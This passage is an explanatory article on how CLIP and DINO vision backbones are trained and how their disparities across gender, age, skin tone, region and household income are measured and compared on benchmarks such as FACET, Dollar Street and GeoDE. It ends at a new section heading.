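# Fairness interventions in CLIP and DINO vision backbones: how pre-training data and architecture shape group disparities

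## What are CLIP and DINO backbones, and how is a group disparity measured?

CLIP and DINO are two families of neural networks that convert an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. OpenAI published CLIP in 2021, and researchers at Facebook AI Research and the French institute Inria published DINO the same year. Both names now also cover their successors. CLIP models learn image features by matching pictures to captions, while DINO models learn them from pictures alone. People mostly use these models as backbones, which are pre-trained image encoders whose output features they reuse for other tasks. Developers often keep the backbone frozen, meaning they leave its weights unchanged and train only a small component on top.

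A group disparity is a difference in how well a model works for different groups. The groups may be people sorted by gender, age or skin tone, or photographs sorted by region or household income.

A disparity in a backbone matters because many systems can reuse the same backbone. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran object detection, segmentation and depth estimation on one frozen backbone, and pointed out that sharing a single pass across tasks saves computation. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) named Florence, CoCa and OWL-ViT as larger models that build on CLIP-style training, and noted its growing use in healthcare. If a backbone gives single-burner stoves nearly the same embeddings as camping lamps, every classifier built on it will struggle to separate the two, however carefully its developers balanced their own data. A component on top can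 reweight what an embedding contains, but it cannot restore a distinction that the embedding lacks. The disparity won't necessarily affect every system built on the backbone, though. Confusing stoves with lamps does no harm to a system that sorts X-rays, so researchers have to measure disparities on the task at hand.

### How CLIP learns

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image–text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder on them together. The text encoder is a transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. The image encoder is either a ResNet, which is a convolutional network, or a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence. In a name such as ViT-B/32, "B" stands for "base", the size of the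 network, and 32 is the width of a patch in pixels.

1. The program draws a batch of $N$ image–text pairs. Radford and colleagues used $N = 32{,}768$.
2. Each encoder outputs a vector for each of its inputs. Learned linear maps project the vectors into one shared space, and the program scales them all to length 1. Call the results $x_i$ for image $i$ and $y_j$ for text $j$.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity $x_i \cdot y_j$ for every image and every text, which fills an $N \times N$ matrix. The $N$ true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other $N^2 - N$ entries are mismatches.
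4. A softmax turns each row into probabilities over the texts and each column into probabilities over the images. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the true partners:

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

This is a contrastive loss, which falls when true pairs move together and mismatched pairs move apart. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity count. If an image has similarity 0.30 to one caption and 0.20 to another, the softmax gives the closer caption about four times the probability of the other at $\tau = 0.07$, where training starts, and about 22,000 times at $\tau = 0.01$. Training adjusts $\tau$ along with the other weights, and Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier $1/\tau$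 at 100 because training was otherwise unstable. The SigLIP variant (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023, *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*) replaces the softmax with a sigmoid, which makes each image–text pairing a separate yes-or-no classification.

Encoding any visual detail that helps match an image with its caption lowers this loss. Captions often mention a person's gender and occupation, so CLIP embeddings carry this information. Some of it is useful. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues observed that a model with no access to gender might fail to distinguish "father" from "mother" in a caption. But the model also learns statistical links between gender and occupation from the same image-caption pairs.

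### How DINO learns

DINO learns from images without captions. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) trained one network, the student, to reproduce the output of another, the teacher, on a different view of the same image. The name is short for self-distillation with no labels. Distillation normally means training a small network to imitate an existing large one, but in DINO the two networks have the same architecture and the teacher is built during training.

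From each image the program cuts two large "global" crops, each typically covering more than half of the picture, and several small "local" crops that cover less than half. It also applies random changes of colour and blur. The student processes every crop, the teacher only the global ones. Each network ends in a projection head that outputs $K$ scores, which a softmax turns into a probability distribution: $P_s$ for the student and $P_t$ for the teacher. The loss is the cross-entropy between them, summed over pairs of different crops:

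$$L_{\text{DINO}} = \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{global}}\;\;\sum_{x'\in\,\text{all},\;x'\neq x}\; -\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_t(x)^{(k)}\log P_s(x')^{(k)}$$

A student that receives a crop showing only a corner of a kitchen is trained to match the teacher's output for a crop showing most of the kitchen. The $K$ outputs don't correspond to categories chosen in advance.

This loss has a useless solution, which researchers call collapse: both networks could output the same distribution for every image. Caron and colleagues prevented it with two adjustments to the teacher. Centring subtracts a running average $c$ of the teacher's scores, so that no single output dominates. On its own, centring pushes the distribution towards uniform. Sharpening, which means a low teacher temperature $\tau_t$, pulls the other way:

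$$P_t(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t(x) - c}{\tau_t}\right), \qquad c \leftarrow m\,c + (1-m)\,\overline{g_t}$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the teacher's vector of scores, $\overline{g_t}$ is its mean over the batch, and $m$ is a rate between 0 and 1. Gradient descent updates only the student. The teacher's weights $\theta_t$ are a moving average of the student's weights $\theta_s$, updated by $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, with $\lambda$ rising from 0.996 to 1 over training. Caron and colleagues found that this averaged teacher outperformed the student throughout training, so the student was trained to match a better model. After training, users discard the projection head and keep the backbone.

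The original DINO trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs, without using the labels. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, moved to 142 million images that an automatic procedure chose for their similarity to existing curated collections. They kept the loss above and added a second, in which the student must match the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. They also replaced simple centring with Sinkhorn–Knopp, a method that normalises the teacher's outputs across a batch. Another added term, the KoLeo regulariser, spreads embeddings out by penalising those that lie too close to their nearest neighbour in the batch. Training ended with a short phase at higher resolution. The largest DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion parameters, and Oquab and colleagues distilled the smaller ones from it. Comparing a smaller DINOv2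 model with the largest therefore means comparing a network with its own teacher, which weakens any conclusion about size.

DINOv3 took the same recipe to 6.7 billion parameters, with a main training set of 1,689 million images from public Instagram posts. At that scale Siméoni and colleagues ran into a problem: long training kept improving the classification of whole images while the features of individual patches deteriorated. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, compares the student with an earlier checkpoint of the teacher. If the rows of $X_S$ and $X_G$ hold the normalised patch features of the student and of that checkpoint, the added loss is

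$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^{\top} - X_G X_G^{\top} \right\rVert_F^2$$

Gram anchoring in DINOv3 lets the features change as long as the similarities between patches stay the same. It mainly improves segmentation and depth estimation, and has mild effects on most whole-image tests. DINOv3 also includes a family of smaller distilled models.

The CLIP and DINO losses have no term for groups of people or places. Both average over training images, so a kind of household that appears in one image in a thousand supplies about a thousandth of the training signal.

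### From embedding to label

CLIP can turn an image embedding into a class prediction without training on the task, a method called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a stove." The text encoder embeds these prompts, and CLIP predicts the class whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding. This rule is a linear classifier, $\hat{y} = \arg\max_c\, w_c \cdot x$, where the weights $w_c$ are the text embedding of class $c$ and $x$ is the image embedding.

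A linear probe has almost the same form, $\hat{y} = \arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot x + b_c)$, but the developer fits its weights using frozen embeddings of labelled images. DINO has no text encoder, so it needs a probe or another method that uses labelled examples. Caron and colleagues also used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which chooses the class by a vote among the 20 or so most similar labelled images.

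This difference makes it harder to compare the two families. Radford and colleagues found that on most datasets zero-shot CLIP scored 10 to 25 points below a linear classifier trained on the same CLIP features. Zero-shot accuracy also depends on the wording of the prompt. Adding "A photo of a" to the class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 prompts raised it by another 3.5. A bare class name can also be ambiguous, since "boxer" may mean an athlete or a dog. If a group's objects go by other names or fit the standard prompt badly, zero-shot accuracy for that group will fall even where the image embeddings are good.

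In *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared two systems. One was CLIP with a ViT-B/32, tested zero-shot. The other was a ResNet-50 pre-trained without labels on a different image collection, whose last layer they retrained on part of ImageNet. The systems differ in architecture, pre-training images, objective and method of classification. The measurements of each system are sound, but they can't show which of these differences matters for a regional gap.

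Fitting the same probe, on the same labelled images, to both frozen backbones removes one of the differences. However, the probe can learn correlations from those images that the backbone never had. It also leaves out the text encoder, which is part of what a zero-shot user of CLIP runs. Zero-shot results also exist for DINOv3, but they depend on a text encoder that Siméoni and colleagues later trained on captions, together with two extra transformer layers on top of the frozen image backbone. A gap in that system may therefore come from the captions.

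### Measures of disparity

Write $Y$ for the true label of an image, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted label and $A$ for the group. The accuracy for group $g$ is $\mathrm{acc}_g = P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid A = g)$. Two measures follow directly:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_g\, \mathrm{acc}_g, \qquad \text{group gap} = \max_g\, \mathrm{acc}_g - \min_g\, \mathrm{acc}_g$$

Suppose a test set has 900 images from a majority group and 100 from a minority group. A model classifies 95% of the majority images and 60% of the minority images correctly. It gets 855 + 60 = 915 of the 1,000 images right, an average accuracy of 91.5%. Its worst-group accuracy is 60%, and the group gap is 35 points. A second model with 91% accuracy on the majority and 90% on the minority has an average accuracy of 90.9%, so it would rank below the first on that measure.

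The gap alone can mislead too. A model with 60% accuracy on both groups has no gap but performs poorly for both, so worst-group accuracy should be reported as well. Some researchers report ratios instead of differences. *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) uses the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' accuracies, taking the largest value across all pairs of groups. For the first model above, this is $\ln(0.95/0.60) \approx 0.46$.

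Accuracy estimates are also less precise for small groups. With 100 minority images, an accuracy of 60% has a 95% margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, and the 35-point gap is about as uncertain. The lowest group accuracy also tends to fall by chance alone as a test set includes more small groups.

In some research, a group is a combination of a label and another attribute. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) defined groups this way in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* to study spurious correlations, which are links between a label and an irrelevant feature that hold in the training data but fail for some groups. For example, two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups, and the group with the lowest accuracy is usually a rare combination. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss, so a model can rely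 on such a link with little reduction in average accuracy. In one of their experiments, an ERM model reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

Accuracy treats all errors alike. Two other measures look at a particular prediction, $\hat{Y} = 1$, such as "doctor". The demographic parity difference between groups $a$ and $b$ compares how often the model makes that prediction:

$$\text{DPD} = \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)\right|$$

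The equalized odds difference makes the same comparison twice, once among images whose true label is 1 (actual doctors) and once among images whose true label is 0 (everyone else):

$$\Delta_y = \left|P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b, Y=y)\right|, \qquad y \in \{0, 1\}$$

$\Delta_1$ is the difference in true-positive rates, and $\Delta_0$ is the difference in false-positive rates. Researchers often report only the larger of the two. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires only $\Delta_1 = 0$.

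Demographic parity and equalized odds can conflict whenever the true label is more common in one group. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, and 50 of the men and 20 of the women are doctors. The table compares a perfect classifier with one that labels exactly 35 people in each group as doctors.

| | Perfect classifier | Classifier with equal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Men labelled "doctor" | 50 (all correct) | 35 (all correct) |
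| Women labelled "doctor" | 20 (all correct) | 35 (20 correct, 15 wrong) |
| Demographic parity difference | 30 points | 0 |
| True-positive rate, men / women | 100% / 100% | 70% / 100% |
| False-positive rate, men / women | 0% / 0% | 0% / 18.75% |
| Accuracy, men / women | 100% / 100% | 85% / 85% |

The perfect classifier satisfies equalized odds but fails demographic parity. The other classifier satisfies demographic parity and has a group gap of zero, yet it misses 30% of the male doctors and none of the female ones. Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity because it can rule out a perfectly accurate predictor and allows careless decisions in one group as long as both groups receive positive predictions at the same rate. Equalized odds, however, takes the true labels as given, so if those labels already reflect discrimination, a model can reproduce it and still satisfy the criterion.

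Parity makes more sense where an image contains no evidence about the matter. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues used this idea to define two biases for CLIP, each of which can describe data or a model. Representation bias is the largest distance between the actual share of any group and a target share. If the target is half men and half women, and 80% of the images show men, the bias is 0.3. For a model, the average probability that it assigns to "man" or "woman" takes the place of the share, measured on images that give no reason to prefer either. Association bias is the largest difference in how often a label, such as "pilot", occurs with a group and without it. The model version, with $f_r(x)$ for the probability of label $r$ and $s_k$ for membership of group $k$, is

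$$\max_{k,\,r}\left|\,\mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f_r(x) \mid s_k = 0]\,\right|$$

This extends demographic parity to many labels and groups. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues warned that the standard measures don't suit CLIP well because its set of possible labels is unlimited. Anyone computing a score must choose which texts to give the model, and a different choice can change the score.

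### Test sets and their group labels

All of these measures require a group label for each image. For images of people, the label comes either from the person pictured or from an annotator's impression of the picture. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) recommends self-reported labels for studying how a model treats users with particular identities, and perceived labels for studying how it treats particular appearances across a wide range of images. Mistakes in either kind of label usually shrink the measured gap. If one in ten images in each labelled group really belonged to the other group, a true gap of 35 points would be measured as 28, assuming that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors.

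The Casual Conversations dataset is unusual because participants reported their own age and gender. For *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI*, Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues (2021) recorded over 45,000 videos of 3,011 paid participants in five US cities. Participants did not report their own skin tone. Eight raters judged it on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Hazirbas and colleagues acknowledged that the scale has only one type for black skin and three for white. The licence allows evaluation but not training on the labels.

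All the labels in *FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) are annotators' perceptions. Trained annotators from several world regions labelled 50,000 people in 32,000 images with one of 52 classes, such as nurse or guitarist, and with perceived gender presentation, age group and skin tone. Three annotators rated each person's skin tone on the ten-step Monk scale, and their ratings were combined. FACET is also for evaluation only. Its classes describe what people do, so it can test whether a model recognises guitarists equally well across groups, whereas most face datasets test the recognition of gender, age or race itself.

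FairFace contains 108,501 faces, mostly from the photo site Flickr, split roughly equally among seven race groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo paid three crowd workers per face to judge race, gender and age, and accepted a label when two agreed. They then trained a model on these labels and manually rechecked the faces where the model's prediction differed from the label.

CelebA is a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs in which annotators, not the celebrities themselves, labelled facial attributes. In the version that Sagawa and colleagues made standard, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Gustafson and colleagues criticised CelebA for subjective and potentially harmful labels such as "attractive" and "chubby".

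Dollar Street and GeoDE group photographs of objects by where they come from, so nobody has to guess a person's identity. *The Dollar Street Dataset* (Gaviria Rojas, Diamos and colleagues, 2022) presents 38,479 photographs of household items, with the region, country and monthly income of each home. The photographs come from 63 countries, according to MLCommons' *Dollar Street* page, and the lowest incomes given in the paper are about 27 dollars a month. GeoDE has 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of object. Ramaswamy and colleagues commissioned them from paid workers in six world regions, with roughly equal numbers from each region. GeoDE does not record household income.

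Waterbirds contains no people. Sagawa and colleagues built it to study spurious correlations under controlled conditions, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. The test set splits each bird type evenly between the backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues calculate average accuracy by weighting the four groups by their shares of the training data, so a Waterbirds average is not the fraction of test images that a model gets right. The group labels come from the way the images were constructed, but some of the bird labels are wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on both the original dataset and a version with corrected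 labels.

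## Which family has the smaller gaps between groups of people and between regions?

Neither family has smaller gaps on every test. When Meta compared frozen backbones on FACET, a DINOv2 model had smaller disparities than a CLIP model by perceived age and skin tone, but a slightly larger one by perceived gender. In tests on photographs of objects, another DINOv2 model had the smallest regional gap of 98 models on GeoDE but still had a large gap on Dollar Street. Researchers usually tested the two families with different classifiers, and the models also differ in size and training data, so these results are better evidence about particular systems than about the two training methods.

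### Perceived gender, age and skin tone

Meta, which made FACET and DINOv2, compared three frozen backbones: the largest DINOv2 model (ViT-g), the most similar image encoder from OpenCLIP, and SEERv2. OpenCLIP is an open-source version of CLIP trained on public web data. SEERv2 learned from uncurated Instagram images without captions. For each FACET class, Meta took the absolute difference in performance between the extreme groups of an attribute, then combined these differences across all classes.

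On this measure, DINOv2 did slightly worse than OpenCLIP for perceived gender presentation but better than both other models for perceived age group and skin tone. Meta concluded that the three models perform similarly overall.

Which model has the smaller gender gap depends on the classes compared. In the "nurse" class, all three models did better on people whom annotators perceived as having more stereotypically female attributes, by 16.9 points for DINOv2, 21.4 for SEERv2 and 23.9 for OpenCLIP. DINOv2 had the smallest gap even though Meta chose this class because it is one of DINOv2's most gender-biased. Across all classes, however, DINOv2's gender disparity was slightly larger than OpenCLIP's, so OpenCLIP must have had smaller gaps in other classes.

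The combined measure also has weaknesses. Absolute differences don't show which group a model favours, so a model that favours women among nurses and men among doctors can score the same as one that favours women in both. They are also never negative, so random error in small classes adds to the total instead of cancelling out. This affects all three models, since they were given the same images, but it makes a small difference between two of them hard to interpret.

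Meta suggested that using an existing CLIP model to filter OpenCLIP's web data could have strengthened links between gender and occupation. It also suggested that DINOv2 may have inherited the under-representation of some groups in ImageNet, because ImageNet guided the selection of DINOv2's training images. The FACET comparison can't test either idea, since the three training sets differ in many other ways.

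*Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) later tested CLIP alone, using zero-shot classification on 25,416 FACET images in 42 classes. The 42 classes exclude ten others, such as student and runner, that describe temporary states and attract too many predictions. It found statistically significant gender disparities in 19 classes and age disparities in only 7. This is compatible with Meta's result, since CLIP can have larger gender gaps than age gaps even though DINOv2's gender gaps are slightly larger than CLIP's. The number of significant classes also depends on how many images each group has, so the test could miss a large age gap in a class with few older people.

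### Regional gaps in 98 models

*Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on Dollar Street and GeoDE. It measured the gap in top-1 accuracy, which counts only the model's first choice, between Europe, the best-served region, and Africa, the worst-served. ResNets had average gaps of 14.5 points on Dollar Street and 5.0 on GeoDE, while the best-performing CLIP model had larger gaps of 17.0 and 6.5 points. A DINOv2 model with 86 million parameters had the smallest GeoDE gap of all, at 2.46 points, but its Dollar Street gap was still substantial.

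More accurate models did not have smaller gaps between regions. As ImageNet accuracy rose across the 98 models, accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast for European images as for African ones, and the gap was more than three times as large in the best models as in the weakest. Part of that increase is arithmetic, because a model that recognises very little in any region cannot have a large gap. Better models still recognised more images from both regions. On GeoDE, the regions improved at similar rates, and ImageNet accuracy did not predict the gap.

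Richards and colleagues found no sign that larger models or larger training sets had smaller gaps, although their estimates were too uncertain to establish a trend. They also compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions trained using five techniques meant to make models more robust. Four of the techniques reduced the gap on one dataset and increased it on the other. Only AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered copies of each image, reduced the gap on both datasets, from 15.2 to 14.2 points on Dollar Street and from 5.0 to 3.1 points on GeoDE.

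On GeoDE, DINOv2's lead of 4 points over the best-performing CLIP model is too large to be sampling error. With about 10,000 photographs per region, a gap has a margin of error of roughly one point if the photographs are independent. DINOv2's lead over the AugMix ResNet-50 is only about 0.6 points, which could be chance. Richards and colleagues took the result as a sign that careful selection of training data can reduce regional gaps, but DINOv2 is a single model, and they tested it differently from the CLIP models.

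All but one of the CLIP models classified images zero-shot, using the class names of Dollar Street and GeoDE. DINOv2 had a classifier for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the researchers used a list of matching classes to convert its predictions to those of the two datasets. For GeoDE, the list covers 36 of the 40 classes and often accepts a broad range of ImageNet classes. For a religious building, "mosque", "church", "monastery", "bell tower" and "altar" all count as correct, whereas a CLIP model had to match the category name.

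The list for Dollar Street is much narrower, and its labels often describe things more typical of richer homes. "Washing clothes/cleaning" becomes "washing machine", "ceiling" becomes "tile roof", and "source of cool" becomes "electric fan". For a photograph of someone washing clothes in a basin, a model is marked correct only if it predicts "washing machine". This probably widens the measured gap for DINOv2 and the ResNets, and may partly explain why DINOv2 did so well on one dataset and not on the other.

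### Household income

The papers that introduced DINOv2 and DINOv3 report results on Dollar Street by income and region. They follow a protocol from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022). If a model has no classifier, the tester trains one on the ImageNet classes that match the objects in Dollar Street. A photograph counts as a hit when any of the model's five most probable labels is correct. The tester then calculates a hit rate for each household and averages these rates, so that a home with many similar photographs doesn't dominate the result.

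The table gives the scores that Siméoni and colleagues published, with gaps calculated from them. The relative drop is the gap divided by the better-served group's score.

| Model | Low income | High income | Gap in points | Relative drop | Africa | Europe | Gap in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEERv2 | 59.7 | 86.6 | 26.9 | 31.1% | 65.9 | 85.6 | 19.7 | 23.0% |
| DINOv2 | 67.4 | 90.5 | 23.1 | 25.5% | 74.0 | 89.7 | 15.7 | 17.5% |
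| DINOv3 | 69.6 | 90.9 | 21.3 | 23.4% | 76.7 | 90.7 | 14.0 | 15.4% |

These gaps differ from some published descriptions. Oquab and colleagues wrote that DINOv2 performed 25.7% worse in Africa than in Europe, and that the difference by income was 31.7%. Their own table has the same DINOv2 scores as the one above, which give gaps of 15.7 points (17.5%) by region and 23.1 points (25.5%) by income. The 25.7 may be a misprint for 15.7, but the income figure has no such obvious explanation. Siméoni and colleagues described a regional difference of over 14% for DINOv3 as an improvement on more than 17% for DINOv2. The DINOv3 figure is close to its gap in points, while the DINOv2 figure is a relative drop. When both models are measured the same way, the improvement is smaller, at 1.7 points in the absolute gap or 2.1 points in the relative drop.

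The gap narrowed because low-income scores rose faster. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, the low-income score rose by 2.2 points and the high-income score by 0.4. DINOv3 still fails 3.3 times as often on low-income photographs (30.4%) as on high-income ones (9.1%). That ratio was 3.4 for DINOv2 and 3.0 for SEERv2, so the relative gap in error rates was no smaller for DINOv3 than for SEERv2, even though accuracy on low-income photographs rose with each model.

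Region and income are hard to separate in this dataset. Goyal and colleagues counted 289 households, including 62 in the low-income group, with incomes of 27 to 90 dollars. Africa had 37 of these low-income households and Europe had none. If every household scored the DINOv3 average for its income group, Africa would score about 76.5 and Europe 88.3, a gap of 11.8 points out of the 14.0 observed. The mix of incomes alone could therefore produce most of the regional gap. But income may not be the real cause, because more than half of the low-income households are African, so the low-income average may itself partly reflect region. The European score is also based on only 34 households.

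The table contains no CLIP model. The nearest equivalent is in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (Gustafson, Richards and colleagues, 2023), which tested CLIP ViT-B/32 zero-shot and also counted a hit when one of five predictions was correct. It reported a 25.7% drop from high to low incomes. CLIP's gap is somewhat larger than DINOv2's 23.1 points if that figure is in percentage points, and almost identical to DINOv2's 25.5% if it is a relative drop. Either way, the difference is small for two models of such different sizes. The tests also used different classes, with Dollar Street's own class names for CLIP and ImageNet classes for DINOv2.

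To look for the source of the errors, Gustafson and colleagues also had annotators record how each photograph differed from three typical images of the same object. The annotators marked unusual texture in 10.2% of photographs from low-income homes but only 2.0% of those from high-income homes. In the low-income photographs, CLIP's errors were most strongly associated with texture, occlusion (something blocking part of the object) and dark lighting. Texture and occlusion were also among the main factors for the other models in the study, including a SEER model pre-trained without captions. Most of those models had income gaps similar to CLIP's. Learning from captions therefore can't be the only source of the problem.

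Newer CLIP-style models have not closed the gaps between income levels and regions. *SigLIP 2* (2025) introduced a successor to SigLIP, trained on multilingual data and with measures to reduce gender bias. At the same model size and resolution, zero-shot accuracy on Dollar Street rose from 52.1% to 55.2%, but the results by income level, and by region on GeoDE, showed very little or no benefit over SigLIP. Representation bias towards one gender changed far more, falling from 35.5% to 7.3%. A large improvement in gender associations can therefore leave geographic gaps almost unchanged.

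The evidence conflicts on whether better models narrow the income gap. *STAMP* (2026), a study of how to predict a model's accuracy on unfamiliar data, tested many models on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The better models gained more accuracy on higher-income households, which agrees with the regional pattern in the 98-model study but conflicts with the DINO results. Scoring may explain some of the conflict. When a model has five attempts, high-income scores are already near 90% and have little room to rise, so any progress appears mostly in the lower-income scores. The incomes in *STAMP* also start at 210 dollars a month, so none of its households would fall in the DINO tests' low-income group.

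### Harmful labels for people

Calling a person a gorilla is a much worse mistake than calling a stove a lamp, so Goyal and colleagues proposed a separate test for mistakes like the first. It involves running a classifier on photographs of people and comparing how often each group receives a harmful label (certain animals or "prison").

Oquab and colleagues applied this test to 2,955 face images from Casual Conversations. They trained a linear classifier for 619 ImageNet classes on frozen DINOv2 embeddings and, for each image, kept any of the five most probable labels that had a probability of at least 0.1. The rate of harmful animal labels was 0.0% for every group. The "crime" label appeared on only two images, both with background bars that looked like prison bars. SEERv2's harmful-label rates were all 0.0%.

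The same test did show a gap in correct labels, which followed gender far more than skin tone. DINOv2 assigned a "human" label to 97.7% of women with lighter skin and 97.3% of women with darker skin, but to 86.1% of men with darker skin and 84.0% of men with lighter skin. One likely reason is that the classifier often chose "beard" for men, which the protocol counts only as "possibly human". SEERv2 had a larger gap, with rates ranging from 79.0% to 95.8%.

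The published rates for CLIP are much higher. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) audited CLIP and BLIP2, another model trained on images and text, using both versions of Casual Conversations. In a later summary of the audit, Hazirbas (2025) reported that CLIP ViT-B/32 gave harmful labels to 57.5% of cisgender women and 27.5% of cisgender men. BLIP2 gave them to a higher share of men (45.7%) than women (33.6%). The most common harmful labels from CLIP's ViT-L/14 model were primates, followed by "pig" and "cockroach".

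The differences by skin tone were larger still. CLIP's harmful-label rate was 72.9% for the darkest skin type and 21.6% for lighter skin, while BLIP2's rates were 44.5% and 6.7%. Hazirbas described BLIP2's disparity as worse, which is true of the ratio between the two rates (6.6 for BLIP2 and 3.4 for CLIP). CLIP has the larger gap in percentage points (51.3 against 37.8) and a higher harmful-label rate for both groups. In the audit, 245 of the 5,566 people received harmful labels in every one of their videos. Larger CLIP encoders were more confident in their harmful predictions.

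The CLIP audit's design made harmful labels much more likely than the DINOv2 test did, so these rates don't show that DINOv2 is safe and CLIP is not. The audit gave CLIP the 1,000 ImageNet labels plus "people" and "face". It took the five closest labels, however weak the match, and counted the result as harmful if most of them were harmful. Because the list had only two general words for a person, at least three of the five labels had to be something else. Those could still be harmless objects, such as sunglasses, so the difference between skin tones needs an explanation, but the design accounts for much of the high overall rates.

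The DINOv2 test, by contrast, used a classifier trained on labelled examples, including ones of "face" and "people", and discarded labels with a probability below 0.1. The probabilities add up to 1, so if the classifier gives "face" 0.95, no other label can reach that threshold. The tests also used different lists of harmful labels. "Cockroach" counted as harmful in the CLIP test but is not on the list used for DINOv2, which comes from Goyal and colleagues.

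Oquab and colleagues also reported their near-zero result only for close-up faces, although Goyal and colleagues designed the test to include a second dataset of people in everyday scenes. In Goyal and colleagues' original study, models pre-trained on Instagram images gave some of the highest rates of harmful labels on the everyday scenes, whatever the training method. A direct comparison with CLIP would need the same 619-class classifier, with the same threshold, on CLIP's frozen embeddings.

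### What the comparisons cannot separate

The Dollar Street results illustrate the problem, because the tests below all use the same photographs but each uses a different method.

| Source | Model | How the model labels images | Scoring | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siméoni and colleagues | DINOv3, 7B parameters | Classifier trained on ImageNet classes | Five predictions, averaged by household | 21.3 points (income), 14.0 points (region) |
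| Gustafson and colleagues | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Zero-shot, Dollar Street class names | Five predictions, averaged by image | 25.7% (income) |
| Richards and colleagues | Best-performing CLIP model | Zero-shot, Dollar Street class names | One prediction | 17.0 points (region) |

The difference between rows does not isolate the effect of captions. DINOv3's regional gap of 14.0 points and the best CLIP model's gap of 17.0 points come from different scoring rules, and the models also differ in classifier, size and pre-training images.

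Meta's FACET test removes some of these differences by freezing all three backbones and using the same photographs, but the backbones still differ in their training data. The OpenCLIP model used as the main comparison for DINOv2 learned from about two billion captioned images, while DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without captions. Oquab and colleagues also blurred identifiable faces in the web images they collected for DINOv2, which might affect what a model learns about age or skin tone. If DINOv2 has a smaller age gap than OpenCLIP, the cause could be the missing captions, the choice of images, the blurring or some combination.

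The developers of the newest models also tested fairness separately. Siméoni and colleagues compared DINOv3 with Perception Encoder, a recent caption-trained family from Meta, on ordinary recognition tasks. On twelve small classification datasets, linear probes averaged 93.0% for DINOv3 and 94.5% for Perception Encoder. However, their fairness table includes only SEERv2, DINOv2 and DINOv3. The fairness results in *SigLIP 2* compare it with its predecessor SigLIP and not with any DINO model. DINOv3 has a measured advantage over DINOv2, and SigLIP 2 over SigLIP, but these results don't show whether DINOv3 or SigLIP 2 has smaller gaps.

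In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the confounding on a smaller scale by training CLIP and DINO models with the same architecture, images and settings. The models reached similar ImageNet accuracy, but CLIP's embeddings captured more about object categories and text in images, while DINO's responded more to colour and style. These differences could matter for homes with unusual textures or dark lighting, but it is hard to predict which model they would favour. Sensitivity to colour and style might help a model recognise an unfamiliar kind of stove, or might lead it to treat the stove as a different object.

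The classifier can be held constant too. *FairSplit* (2026) trained the same kind of small component on frozen CLIP and DINOv2 backbones, using CelebA with gender as the sensitive attribute. It aimed to test a method for reducing bias, which improved every fairness measure on all the backbones. However, the backbones still had different pre-training data. Combining the two designs would give a much clearer answer. Researchers would train a matched CLIP and DINO pair, fit identical classifiers to their frozen embeddings, and measure the group gaps on FACET and GeoDE. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether a difference of a few points is stable. Goyal and colleagues recommended this check but did not carry it out on their own models.

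## How do the source, amount and filtering of image–text data change CLIP's gaps?

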